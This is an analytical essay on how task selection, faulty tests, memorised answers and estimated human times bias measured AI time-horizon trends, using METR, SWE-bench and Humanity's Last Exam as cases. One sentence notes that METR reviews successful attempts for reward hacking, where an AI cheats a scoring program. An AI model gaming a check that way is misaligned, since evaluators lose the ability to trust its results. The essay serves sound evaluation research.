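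Witkin also argues that METR's human times are too high for long tasks. A person with the right expertise might finish a supposedly five-hour task in one hour, but nobody can do a two-second task much faster. Correcting the times would narrow the range of task lengths and slow the measured growth. Kwa replies that task lengths cover roughly a 10,000-fold range, so even errors that vary with task length would not affect the doubling time much.

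Whether Kwa's reply holds depends on the size of the error. METR's 2025 trend covered 10.8 doublings. If experts would finish hour-long tasks twice as fast and the shortest tasks no faster, 9.8 doublings remain and the doubling time rises from 212 days to about 234. Kwa's reply holds in that case. But the maintainers of METR's own code were 5 to 18 times as fast as its contractors. If that ratio applied to all hour-long tasks and none of the shortest ones, the doubling time would be between about 270 and 345 days.

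If experts are faster by the same factor on one-hour and ten-hour tasks, the correction would leave the recent growth rate unchanged and slow only the growth from seconds to hours. Accepting Witkin's argument could therefore lower the estimated long-run rate while making the recent acceleration look greater.

The evidence for his second claim is therefore much weaker than for his first, at least for recent years, and it is unclear whether the growth rate also applies to work that the suite excludes.

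### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues studied this question by comparing tasks within their own suite. They listed 16 "messiness" factors that make real work harder, such as an environment that changes on its own or a result that a program cannot fully grade. A task's messiness score is the number of these factors it has. They scored every task that takes people at least a minute and compared the AIs' success rates with the rates that task length alone would predict.

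Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8.1 percentage points, and the average messiness score was 3.2. If the effect is linear, an AI that succeeds half the time on a task of average messiness would succeed 11% of the time on an equally long task with a score of 8. With b = 1, its horizon on tasks that messy would be an eighth of its horizon on tasks of average messiness.

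Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a less messy half. The AIs did worse on the messier half but improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau. This is the most direct evidence that the selection criteria affect the level of the trend and not its slope.

But the test covered a narrow range of messiness. No task scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A program could grade even the messiest tasks, so companies could train AIs on similar ones. The comparison also ended with the AIs of early 2025, so it would not show any gap that training has opened since then.

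Witkin thinks METR should have made performance on the messier half of its tasks the main result, because no AI succeeded on more than 30% of them. That figure is a useful warning about the level of AI performance, but a plain success rate is not comparable with a time horizon. Estimating a time horizon for the messier tasks would require fitting a separate success curve to them, and there may be too few to do that well.

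### Horizons in other domains

The choice of domain can produce absurd time horizons. Epoch AI cites a rough calculation for chess by its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu, in which AIs already had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s. The calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time, but the general point holds because a chess program's horizon didn't indicate what it could do in other domains.

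METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. The best AIs had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes on software, mathematics contests and science questions, which were doubling every two to six months. When the AIs had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Kwa blames the shorter horizons partly on poor perception.

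OSWorld, one of the screen-based benchmarks, consisted of simple jobs that took people a median of 112 seconds. In 2025 people completed about 73% of them, and the best AI completed just over 40%. An AI could therefore have a horizon of more than an hour on METR's suite and still fail most two-minute jobs in an office program.

METR's comparison supports the idea that doubling times vary much less between domains than horizons do, but a range of two to six months is still wide. Over 24 months, a horizon that doubles every two months grows 4,096-fold, while one that doubles every six months grows 16-fold. If two domains started with equal horizons and kept growing at those rates, one horizon would end up 256 times as long as the other.

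The comparison also shares a weakness with the messiness test, in that programs can score most of the nine benchmarks. An exception was Tesla's self-driving software, which METR assessed from driving on real roads. Its horizon doubled about every 20 months. This single case cannot show that AI improves more slowly at work outside benchmarks, because driving software differs from a language-based agent in many ways.

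SWE-bench Verified presents a similar difficulty. Kwa and colleagues attributed its 70-day doubling time to annotators who underestimated how long the easiest issues take. AI training could also have contributed, since the issues and their fixes are public and the projects' own tests score the answers. Timing people on the easy issues could test this. If the measured times raised the doubling time to the 104 days of METR's suite, the annotators' underestimates would account for the whole difference.

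### Work that people judge

Automated tests can also pass work that a person would reject. In August 2025 METR reported on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's work passed the projects' tests in 38% of cases, but when METR reviewed the work as a whole, none of it was ready to merge. The usual problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code.

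A success rate of zero shows that a test can overstate how useful AIs are, but it doesn't show how fast they are improving. Later AIs might quickly learn to write tidy code, since this is a separate skill from fixing the bug. To find out, METR would need people to judge the work of several generations of AIs by the same standard.

Researchers who use people's ratings must also choose a pass mark. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides (2026)* uses thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output on labour-market tasks. A score of 7 or more counts as minimally sufficient, 8 or more as average, and 9 as superior. Success rates are much lower at the superior level, so the measured horizon depends heavily on which standard an employer would accept.

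How much those horizons grow also depends on how strongly task length predicts success. A shallow success curve magnifies real improvements just as it magnifies selection errors, as *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* illustrates. If the chance of success at the old horizon rises from 50% to 60%, the horizon becomes 1.5 times as long with a slope of b = 1, but 7.6 times as long with b = 0.2.

Broad office work could therefore have a shorter doubling time than software even if AIs' success rates on both rose equally fast. In the extreme case, task length does not predict success at all, and the horizon is meaningless. Something like this happened with SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. Kwa notes that a job's price, which should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, did not correlate with an AI's success rate, and he does not know why.

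METR has begun to test judgement more directly. In September 2026 it used five tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release (METR, 2026). One, which a program can score, was a race to train a small language model on a limited budget. Another used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated.

In November Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that rely heavily on judgement to METR's wider report on AI research abilities. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an account in MIT Technology Review, AIs had to design new evaluations for one task, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none of them useful. On another task, AIs were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

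The designs had nevertheless improved. METR rated the work of newer AIs such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is evidence of progress on judgement-heavy work, but without tasks of graded length, nobody can tell from two verbal grades whether the length of task AIs can handle doubled once that year or four times. Matt Putz, who worked on the report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

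### Tasks from inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies also have data from the tasks their own staff give to AIs during ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge which of its researchers' tasks had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

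OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which includes estimates of how often agents completed tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

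These four percentages are enough for a rough calculation of time horizons. If every task in a group is treated as having the group's geometric midpoint length, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, each month's two success rates determine its success curve. The table gives the results with a separate slope for each month and with one slope shared by both months.

| Slope of the success curve | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
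|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate (1.0 in March, 0.66 in October) | 51 minutes to 2.2 hours | 5.0 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Shared (0.83) | 37 minutes to 2.5 hours | 3.5 months | 7 to 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

The data are compatible with either rapid growth or very little growth in the 80% horizon. Both estimates lie far below two hours, where the shorter of the two task groups begins, so they depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. Data on 15-minute tasks would resolve this much better than a more elaborate fit. The 50% horizons are less fragile, and they double every 3.5 to 5 months, which is not obviously slower than METR's recent trend.

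This matters for the strongest published argument from the internal data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons that Naam estimated from ECI, an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For matching AIs, his estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

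Naam's largest ratios are higher still. He put the 80% horizon of the best AIs at 26.7 hours on September 1, which is 133 times his central estimate of OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times his estimate of Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. But 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, and it is about as long as the 50% horizon of up to 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured for public AIs with METR's newest suite. If the 80% horizon is a fifth to a tenth of the 50% horizon, it would be 2.7 to 5.4 hours, or 14 to 27 times OpenAI's internal horizon.

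Differences in how the two organisations estimate human time could explain much of the remaining gap. METR measures how long newcomers take, while OpenAI's estimates may reflect how long its own researchers would need. If those researchers are 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers, as the maintainers of METR's code are, OpenAI might rate a three-hour METR task at 10 to 36 minutes. The two organisations could then report very different horizons for equally capable AIs.

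Impossible requests also shorten the 80% horizon, an objection that Naam addresses in an addendum. Benchmark builders try to remove impossible tasks, but researchers sometimes ask for things that cannot work. If 15% of requests are impossible, an AI has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With b = 1, this shortens the 80% horizon from a quarter to a sixteenth of the 50% horizon on the possible tasks.

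The gap remains, and Naam is right that mechanical scoring favours clear-cut work. But in OpenAI's results, agents did not always do better on work that a program can score. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves AIs to users, even though monitoring requires more judgement and a program can test much of the serving code. The monitoring jobs may have been shorter, or the serving code may have depended on more knowledge of OpenAI's systems.

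Internal data are selective too. In its September analysis, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed many of the tasks that are hardest to judge. Researchers also decide what to delegate, and they are unlikely to give an agent work they expect it to ruin. Both kinds of selection would tend to raise measured success rates.

They could, however, make growth look slower than it was. OpenAI says its researchers have been handing agents more long and high-level tasks as the agents improve. If the tasks within each time group have also become harder, the October agents faced a harder set than the March agents did, and the doubling times in the table are too long.

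## Choosing tasks by whether AIs have solved them

Builders also choose tasks after seeing how AIs do on them. Some drop the tasks that no AI has solved, because they suspect those tasks are faulty. Others include a task only if current AIs fail it, because a test that AIs already pass can measure little further progress. Although these rules remove tasks from opposite ends of the difficulty range, both can make progress look faster than it is.

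### Dropping the tasks that no AI solves

Suppose a suite has ten 16-hour tasks. An older AI solves none of them, a newer one solves three, other AIs solve two more, and no AI has solved the remaining five. If the suite's builders drop those five, the newer AI's success rate on 16-hour tasks doubles from 30% to 60%, while the older AI's stays at zero.

If the newer AI's horizon depended on these tasks alone, dropping the five would lengthen it from 6.9 hours to 24 hours (with b = 1). The change is smaller if the suite also includes shorter tasks. With ten one-hour tasks and ten four-hour tasks, on which the newer AI does as well as a 6.9-hour horizon predicts, dropping the five lengthens its horizon to only about 9.8 hours. The horizon of an older AI, initially six and a half minutes, lengthens by about 3%. If the two AIs came out 24 months apart, the measured gap between them grows from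 six doublings to almost six and a half, and the doubling time falls from 4 months to 3.7.

The newer AI gains more because a failure lowers the fitted horizon in proportion to the curve's predicted chance of success. On a 16-hour task, that chance was 30% for the newer AI and under 1% for the older one, so the older AI's failures on such tasks had hardly affected its horizon. In the case-control formula's terms, the rule removes five of the newer AI's seven failures at 16 hours and none of its successes.

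There is still a good case for dropping tasks, since some are broken. A scoring program may reject correct answers, or the instructions may omit something the program checks. Impossible tasks shorten measured horizons just as impossible requests do in OpenAI's internal data. If they make up a tenth of the tasks at every length and b = 1, an AI's measured 50% horizon is a fifth too short and its 80% horizon is half what it should be.

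The error may be larger for AIs with longer horizons, because long tasks have more parts that can go wrong. If 10% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 16-hour tasks are impossible, the measured horizon would be about a fifth too short for an AI whose true horizon is one hour, and up to three fifths too short for an AI whose true horizon is 16 hours. Keeping every task could therefore also distort measured progress, in this case by making growth between the two AIs look one doubling too low.

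Faulty tasks matter even more at high reliability thresholds. In METR's note on the limits of time horizons, Kwa points out that if faulty tasks cap a benchmark's score at 98%, every AI's estimated 99% horizon is zero. He thinks measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

### Broken or merely hard

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an unsolved task is broken. Let w be the share of tasks that are broken and q the chance that at least one AI solves a sound task. If no AI ever solves a broken task, then

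P(broken, given unsolved) = w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − q))

Suppose 10% of tasks are unsound (w = 10%). If the tasks are short and a sound one has a 99% chance of being solved by at least one AI, the probability that an unsolved task is unsound is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or 92%. If the tasks are long and that chance is 60%, the probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or 22%.

Out of 100 short tasks, the rule drops the ten broken ones and about one sound one. If the newest AI solves 98% of the sound tasks, its measured success rate is 88% on all 100 tasks and 99% on those left after the rule is applied. Dropping tasks is clearly better here, because 99% is much closer to the AI's 98% success rate on sound tasks.

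Out of 100 long tasks, the rule drops ten broken ones and 36 sound ones. Suppose the newest AI solves half of the 90 sound tasks. If all 100 tasks are kept, its measured success rate is 45%, close to the true 50%. If the 46 unsolved tasks are dropped, its rate is 45 out of 54, or 83%. If all of these tasks take 16 hours and b = 1, the AI's true horizon is 16 hours, but its measured horizon is 13 hours with every task kept and 80 hours with the unsolved ones dropped. The rule removes broken tasks at the short end of the suite, but at the long end it also removes sound tasks that are still unsolved, which inflates the AI's measured success rate.

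The probability depends on both inputs, and builders rarely know either of them well.

| Share of tasks that are broken | Some AI solves 99% of sound tasks | 90% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 12% |
| 10% | 92% | 53% | 22% |
| 30% | 98% | 81% | 52% |

As AIs improve, tasks move left in this table. A long task that no AI has solved today is probably just hard, but if the next generation solves 90% of the sound tasks of that length and still fails this one, it is more likely than not to be broken. Builders who wait before dropping unsolved tasks therefore lose fewer sound ones. They can also look for other evidence that a task is sound, ideally that a person has completed it under the same conditions.

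### Bounds on the result

Builders can publish a trend before they know which unsolved tasks are broken by calculating it twice, first treating every unsolved task as sound and then treating every one as broken. Publishing both results shows readers how much the trend depends on those tasks. In the example with ten 16-hour tasks, the newer AI's horizon lies between 6.9 and 9.8 hours and the doubling time lies between 3.7 and 4 months, depending on how many of the five unsolved tasks are broken.

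With 100 long tasks, the same calculation gives a range of 13 to 80 hours, which is too wide to be of much use. Inspecting a random sample of the unsolved tasks narrows the range. If engineers find that about 22% of the sample is broken, the analyst can count each unsolved task as 0.78 of a task. The 46 unsolved tasks then count as 36, which lowers the total from 100 to 90, and the success rate is 45 out of 90, the correct 50%.

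The two extremes bound each AI's horizon if every AI has the same slope b. If each AI has its own slope, they may not, because removing a failure on a short task can shorten a strong AI's 50% horizon, as Barry found with Claude Opus 4.6. It is worth adding a third calculation that drops the short unsolved tasks and keeps the long ones, because that choice follows from Bayes' rule.

These calculations all assume that any task an AI has passed is sound. If a scoring program accepts wrong answers, or an AI saw the answer during training, the true value can fall outside the bounds.

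### Unsolved tasks in different statistical models

How much an unsolved task affects the result also depends on the statistical model. METR's fits use the time a task takes humans as the only measure of its difficulty, so an unsolved 16-hour task counts as a failure at 16 hours for every AI and helps estimate where each AI's success curve falls.

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and tasks' difficulty together, from who solved what. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, an AI with ability a attempts a task of difficulty d, and

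log odds of success = a − d

If every AI fails a task, raising its difficulty d always makes the model fit the failures better. A d of 10 fits better than 5, and 20 fits better still, so there is no finite best estimate. Once d is infinite, every AI's predicted chance of success is zero, and the failures don't affect any AI's estimated ability. A plain Rasch model therefore gives the AIs the same ranking and spacing whether or not the builders drop the unsolved tasks.

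This avoids the problem only while the result stays on the model's own scale of ability. To turn abilities into time horizons, an analyst has to relate difficulty to human time. In the method Nguyen and Fithian describe, the analyst estimates abilities and difficulties, fits a curve of difficulty against human time, and then finds the human time at which an AI has an even chance of success. An infinitely difficult task cannot be included when fitting the curve. Leaving it out makes 16-hour tasks look easier on average than they are, so the estimated horizons are too long.

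Nguyen and Fithian's fullest model solves the technical problem with a prior, an assumption made before seeing the results. The prior is that a task's difficulty is probably near the average for tasks that take humans the same time. The model combines this prior with the results of every AI that attempted the task. An unsolved 16-hour task therefore gets a higher difficulty estimate than a typical 16-hour task, but the estimate is finite, and the task still counts in estimating how difficulty relates to human time.

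The same model gives each task family a shared component of difficulty, which can help to find broken tasks. If AIs solve nine tasks in a family but never the tenth, even though it takes people no longer than the others, the tenth will stand out as unusually hard for its length and family, making it a good candidate for inspection. The prior does not distinguish hard tasks from broken ones, because it assumes that a sufficiently capable AI could solve any task. An analyst could add a small prior probability that a task is impossible, and fitting the model would then update that probability for each task by Bayes' rule.

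### Audits of SWE-bench

Software engineers have checked SWE-bench and its successors closely enough to show how often hard tasks are faulty. In each task, an AI has to fix an issue without seeing the tests that will score its code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two rounds of checking. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks for vague instructions and unfair tests, with three people reviewing each task independently, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers judged the tasks and not how AIs had done on them, so this filtering did not select directly on success. It can still change the mix of tasks, since the vague tasks may also be the hard ones.

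The second round did start from AI results. OpenAI ran its o3 system 64 times on every task and selected the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of those, the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. One task was to add support for Python's type hints, but its tests tried to import a function named get_annotation, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests also checked features that were not part of the task. The other seven had various faults.

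That share falls between the two values in the Bayes example, 22% and 92%. If OpenAI had dropped all 138 tasks, it would have lost 56 in which the engineers found no serious fault. These would have been some of the most informative tasks left, because the best AIs still sometimes failed them.

The 82 faulty tasks make it hard to interpret the recent scores. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If AIs could not pass any of the faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and an AI at 80.9% would already have solved 97% of the sound ones. The ceiling would then explain most of the slowdown. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark stagnant rather than saturated when the top AIs' scores are too close to distinguish but still below its ceiling, and lists flaws in the benchmark as one possible cause.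 But the paper's index uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so it cannot show whether the last fifth of a benchmark's tasks are hard or faulty.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One Django task required an edit_only parameter that the instructions did not call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. When OpenAI used another AI to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks.

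A rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is 30 more solved tasks, so memory of this kind could in principle account for all of it, although earlier AIs may have remembered some of the same fixes. Such memory also weakens any rule that looks for broken tasks among the unsolved ones. If AIs pass 40% of broken tasks from memory, the probability that an unsolved long task is broken falls from 22% to 14%, and many broken tasks stay in the suite because they look solvable.

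OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 286 to be broken, and engineers, reviewing separately, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

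The best AI must have passed at least 105 broken tasks, because its score of 80.3% is 587 tasks and the engineers' count leaves only 482 sound ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the AI passed all of these, it also passed at least 36 tasks with some other fault, perhaps by guessing or remembering what the tests required. Builders who drop only unsolved tasks would have kept all 105 broken tasks.

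### Checking failures more often than passes

When a strong AI fails a short task, an engineer has a reason to check the scoring program, but people rarely check it after a pass. The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified deliberately covered only the 138 tasks that o3 failed at least some of the time. Tests that accept wrong answers are more likely to be among the 362 tasks it left out, which o3 solved reliably.

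The choice of which tasks to inspect affects which faults an audit finds. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post from the day after OpenAI recommended that benchmark, reports an audit of 100 tasks picked at random. The most common fault was lenient tests, and many barely checked the feature that the task asked for. OpenAI's later audit also looked for lenient tests, but it selected tasks for human review partly by using records of AIs' failures. Lenient tests were the main problem in 15% of the tasks that its agent-based review judged broken and in about 28% of those that the engineers judged broken. One would expect checks that focus on failures to find a smaller share of lenient tests, as OpenAI's did, but one person's judgement of 100 tasks is not conclusive.

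Checking only the tasks an AI fails can make its score less accurate. Imagine 100 tasks, of which ten have tests that reject every solution and another ten have tests that accept anything. An AI that correctly solves 60% of each group loses six points to the strict tests and gains four from the lenient ones, so it scores 58%. If the builders investigate its failures and repair only the strict tests, its score rises to 64%, which is four points from the true figure instead of two. They would have to repair the lenient tests as well to bring the score to 60%.

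Repairing only the strict tests can make measured growth more accurate even when it makes the scores less accurate. The remaining lenient tests help weak AIs most, because weak AIs submit more wrong answers. An AI that really solves 20% of tasks then scores 28%, and one that really solves 90% scores 91%, so the measured growth in log-odds between them is about 9% too low. With neither kind of test repaired, it would be nearly 30% too low.

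METR reviews successful attempts for reward hacking, which partly guards against counting wrong solutions as passes. But a reviewer looking for cheating may overlook a wrong solution that passed a weak test without the AI trying to cheat.

### Admitting only the tasks that AIs fail

The opposite rule excludes tasks that AIs have solved. The best-known test built this way is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, with short answers that a program can check. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, wanted a test that the AIs of 2024 could not pass. According to Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for the exam, nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for a share of $500,000 in prizes.

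Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested each question submitted to *Humanity's Last Exam* on several leading AIs, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every AI got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one AI got it right, since that AI might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 submission attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the screening and went to expert reviewers.

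This procedure understates the ability of the AIs used for screening, because of regression to the mean. Cases selected for unusually bad results got those results partly through bad luck, so they will usually do better next time even if nothing has really changed.

Suppose an AI faces 1,000 candidate questions. It always gets 100 right, gets another 200 right half the time, and never gets the other 700, so its true score is 20%. After one attempt at each question, the organisers discard the 200 or so it answered correctly. About 100 of the remaining 800 are questions it gets right half the time, so on a second attempt it scores about 50 out of 800, or 6%.

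The rise from zero to 6% is entirely due to luck evening out. The score is still far below 20% because the organisers removed the questions that suited this AI. A second AI that is equally good overall, but whose strengths are unrelated to those of the first, would score 20% on the same 800 questions, because the screening did not disproportionately remove the questions that suited it. A plot of the two scores by release date would show the success rate more than tripling, though the second AI is no better than the first.

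Real AIs share many of their strengths, so a newer AI's advantage over the screening AIs will usually be smaller than this. The bias inflates the measured gain from the screening AIs to the first AIs not used for screening, but it has much less effect on comparisons between later AIs. If a new AI is closely related to a screening AI, part of the bias may last another generation.

Phan and colleagues reported first scores ranging from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which was not used for screening. Of the AIs that were, o1 scored highest, at 8.0%. The gap between those two top scores may reflect both progress and selection. The comparison is also inexact because o3-mini attempted only the questions without images. Phan and colleagues attribute the screening AIs' non-zero scores to guessing and to noise in their answers. They warn that small gains close to zero are not strong evidence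 of progress.

### Faulty questions in a hard exam

Screening questions against AIs also lets in faulty ones. If the official answer is wrong, an AI that answers correctly is marked as having failed, so the question is very likely to pass the screening. The 13,000 questions that passed were about 19% of the logged attempts. If 3% of the attempts had wrong official answers and all of those passed, they would make up about 16% of the questions that passed. Contributors could also reword a question until the AIs failed, which may favor ambiguous questions as well as difficult ones.

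Expert review should remove many of these faults, but apparently did not remove all of them. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer to 15.4% of the questions. Disagreement does not prove that an answer is wrong, especially at the edge of a field. Still, other researchers later raised concerns about errors, and Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) systematically checked and revised the exam in *HLE-Verified*. Scale Labs also notes that questions withdrawn after release were partly replaced from a backup pool, so early and late scores do not come from exactly the same exam.

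The organisers have since produced a refined version of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AIs independently, replaced the original exam with it in October 2026, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original as a legacy evaluation. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%.

The rise from single digits to 68% in under two years is far too large to come from selection alone, but selection could account for a good part of it. In the example with 1,000 candidates, screening divided the AI's odds of success by 3.75. If it divided o1's odds by the same factor, o1's 8.0% would correspond to about 25% on unscreened questions of the same kind, and the rise to 68%, measured in log-odds, would be about two fifths smaller. Nobody has measured the real factor, and to do so the organisers would have to test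 o1 and later AIs on a random sample of the rejected submissions.

The refinement affects the other score in the comparison. If 15% of the original questions had wrong official answers, an AI that gets 68% of sound questions right would score about 58% on the original exam. The mix of questions also affects the score. HLE-Diamond is half reasoning questions, on which Opus 5.5 scores 78%, and half knowledge questions, on which it scores 58%. If three quarters of the questions had tested reasoning, Opus 5.5 would score 73% overall.

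### A gentler version of the rule

Builders can screen out easy tasks without causing so much regression to the mean. Artificial Analysis uses only the 40 hardest of CritPt v2's 70 research-level physics questions in its index. It removed the 30 that seven leading AIs had all solved in all five attempts, a standard that requires 35 correct answers. If the attempts were independent, a question that each AI solves 90% of the time would have only a 2.5% chance of meeting this standard, so luck plays little part in which questions are removed. By contrast, a single correct answer from one AI could disqualify a question from Humanity's Last Exam.

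Removing reliably solved questions still changes what the score means. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the hard subset. If it also solves all 30 removed questions, it would score 84% on the full set. An earlier AI that solves half of the removed questions and a tenth of the hard ones would score 27% on the full set and 10% on the subset. In log-odds, the gap between the two AIs is nearly a fifth larger on the subset. Both figures are valid, but scores from the subset can't be used to continue a trend from the full set.

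Some revisions change scores very little. When Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge and invented answers, it removed saturated and public questions, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Scores fell by an average of 2 points, with a median of 0.6.

### Writing tasks for the next generation of AIs

Builders can have the same effect without running any AI on the candidate tasks, by guessing what AIs will be able to do. In METR's note, Kwa writes that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that AIs can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. He acknowledges that this may cause selection bias.

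This habit combines the two rules. It leaves out tasks that current AIs can already do, which lowers their scores, and tasks that look hopeless, which raises their successors' scores. Suppose AIs can't do any 16-hour tasks yet, but will learn to do a third of them within two years and the rest later. If the builders predict perfectly and write only tasks from that first third, the measured success rate rises from zero to 100% in two years, while the rate on all 16-hour tasks rises only to 33%.

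No one predicts that well, so the real bias must be smaller. METR also has a practical reason to choose tasks this way, because a task that every AI solves, or that none will solve for five years, costs as much to build as any other but does little to distinguish the AIs in between. Like any drift, the bias should matter most over short periods. If METR wrote a new batch of tasks in the same way every two years, measured horizons would grow too fast as AIs mastered each batch, then fall back towards their true values when the next batch arrived.

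METR could estimate the size of this effect by asking builders to record when they expect an AI to solve each candidate task, and by building a few tasks chosen at random from those they would normally reject as too hard. If AIs solved these tasks at the same rate as others of the same length, the builders' guesses would have had little influence on the trend.

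## Failed human attempts and tasks with no human time

METR averages only the successful human attempts at a task, so failed attempts don't affect its listed length. Suppose one skilled person finishes a task in three hours and two others give up after eight. METR would list it as a three-hour task, although most of the people who tried it needed more than eight hours.

If nobody completes or attempts a task, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. METR also takes some times from quality checks, in which someone works through a task to test it. Nguyen and Fithian report that about 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, the suite METR introduced in January 2026, have estimated rather than measured times. METR has human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so 84% of these tasks have estimates, compared with about 20% of the shorter ones. This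 is one reason Cotra does not take Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally.

A task's listed length can therefore be an average over several people, the time of the one person who succeeded, or a guess. Nguyen and Fithian improve the success curves but do not address these differences, because they assume that METR measures human time well and that human time means the same thing for every task.

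### Counting a failure as a bound

To use a failed attempt as a bound, an analyst has to assume how completion times vary between people. Analysts usually assume a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Each attempt then contributes one factor to a product. A success after t hours contributes the density f(t), which measures how likely a time close to t is. A failure after c hours contributes P(T > c), the probability of needing longer than c hours. The best estimate of the typical time is the one that makes the product largest.

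If two people finish in 2 and 4 hours and a third fails after 8, the product is

f(2) × f(4) × P(T > 8)

Three attempts are too few to estimate how much people's times vary, so the spread has to come from other data. Barry estimated it from METR tasks with several successful attempts and found a standard deviation of 0.78 on the log scale, which means about two thirds of people finish within a factor of 2.2 of the typical time. With that spread, the product is largest when the typical time is about 4.7 hours. METR's rule gives 2.8 hours, the geometric mean of 2 and 4.

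If the typical time is 4.7 hours, the people who need more than 8 hours take 12.7 hours on average (again a geometric mean). The failure therefore counts as a 12.7-hour attempt, and the geometric mean of 2, 4 and 12.7 is 4.7. Counting the failure as a success at 8 hours would give only 4 hours. If the third person had given up after one hour, the failure would matter much less, and the estimate would be 3.0 hours. In the earlier example, with one success at three hours and two failures at eight, the estimate is 9 hours, three times the length METR would list.

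This method cannot estimate the length of a task that nobody completed. The product contains only the probabilities that people would need longer than they spent, and these keep rising as the assumed length rises, so there is no finite best estimate. The analyst needs an expert's guess, but can combine it with the failures. For example, an expert might guess 10 hours without knowing that a skilled person failed after 8. If such guesses are as accurate as Barry found, the combined estimate is about 16 hours.

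### METR's reason for leaving failures out

In METR's note on the limits of time horizons, Kwa explains that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. He accepts that treating their failures as bounds on how long a task takes would increase the estimated task lengths.

The method can still use an attempt that ended for a reason unrelated to the task. If a contractor stops because their working day ends after eight hours, they still needed more than eight to finish. But the method requires that people who stop at a given point have, on average, as much work left as those who continue.

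Real failures can violate this condition in either direction. Someone who quits because they are stuck probably has more work left than someone who carries on, so the method underestimates the task's length. Someone who misreads an instruction and submits almost correct work after eight hours may have needed only ten more minutes, so counting that attempt as 12.7 hours overestimates it. Time spent waiting for a broken server shouldn't count towards the bound. METR's objection is therefore a better reason to sort the failures by cause than to discard them all.

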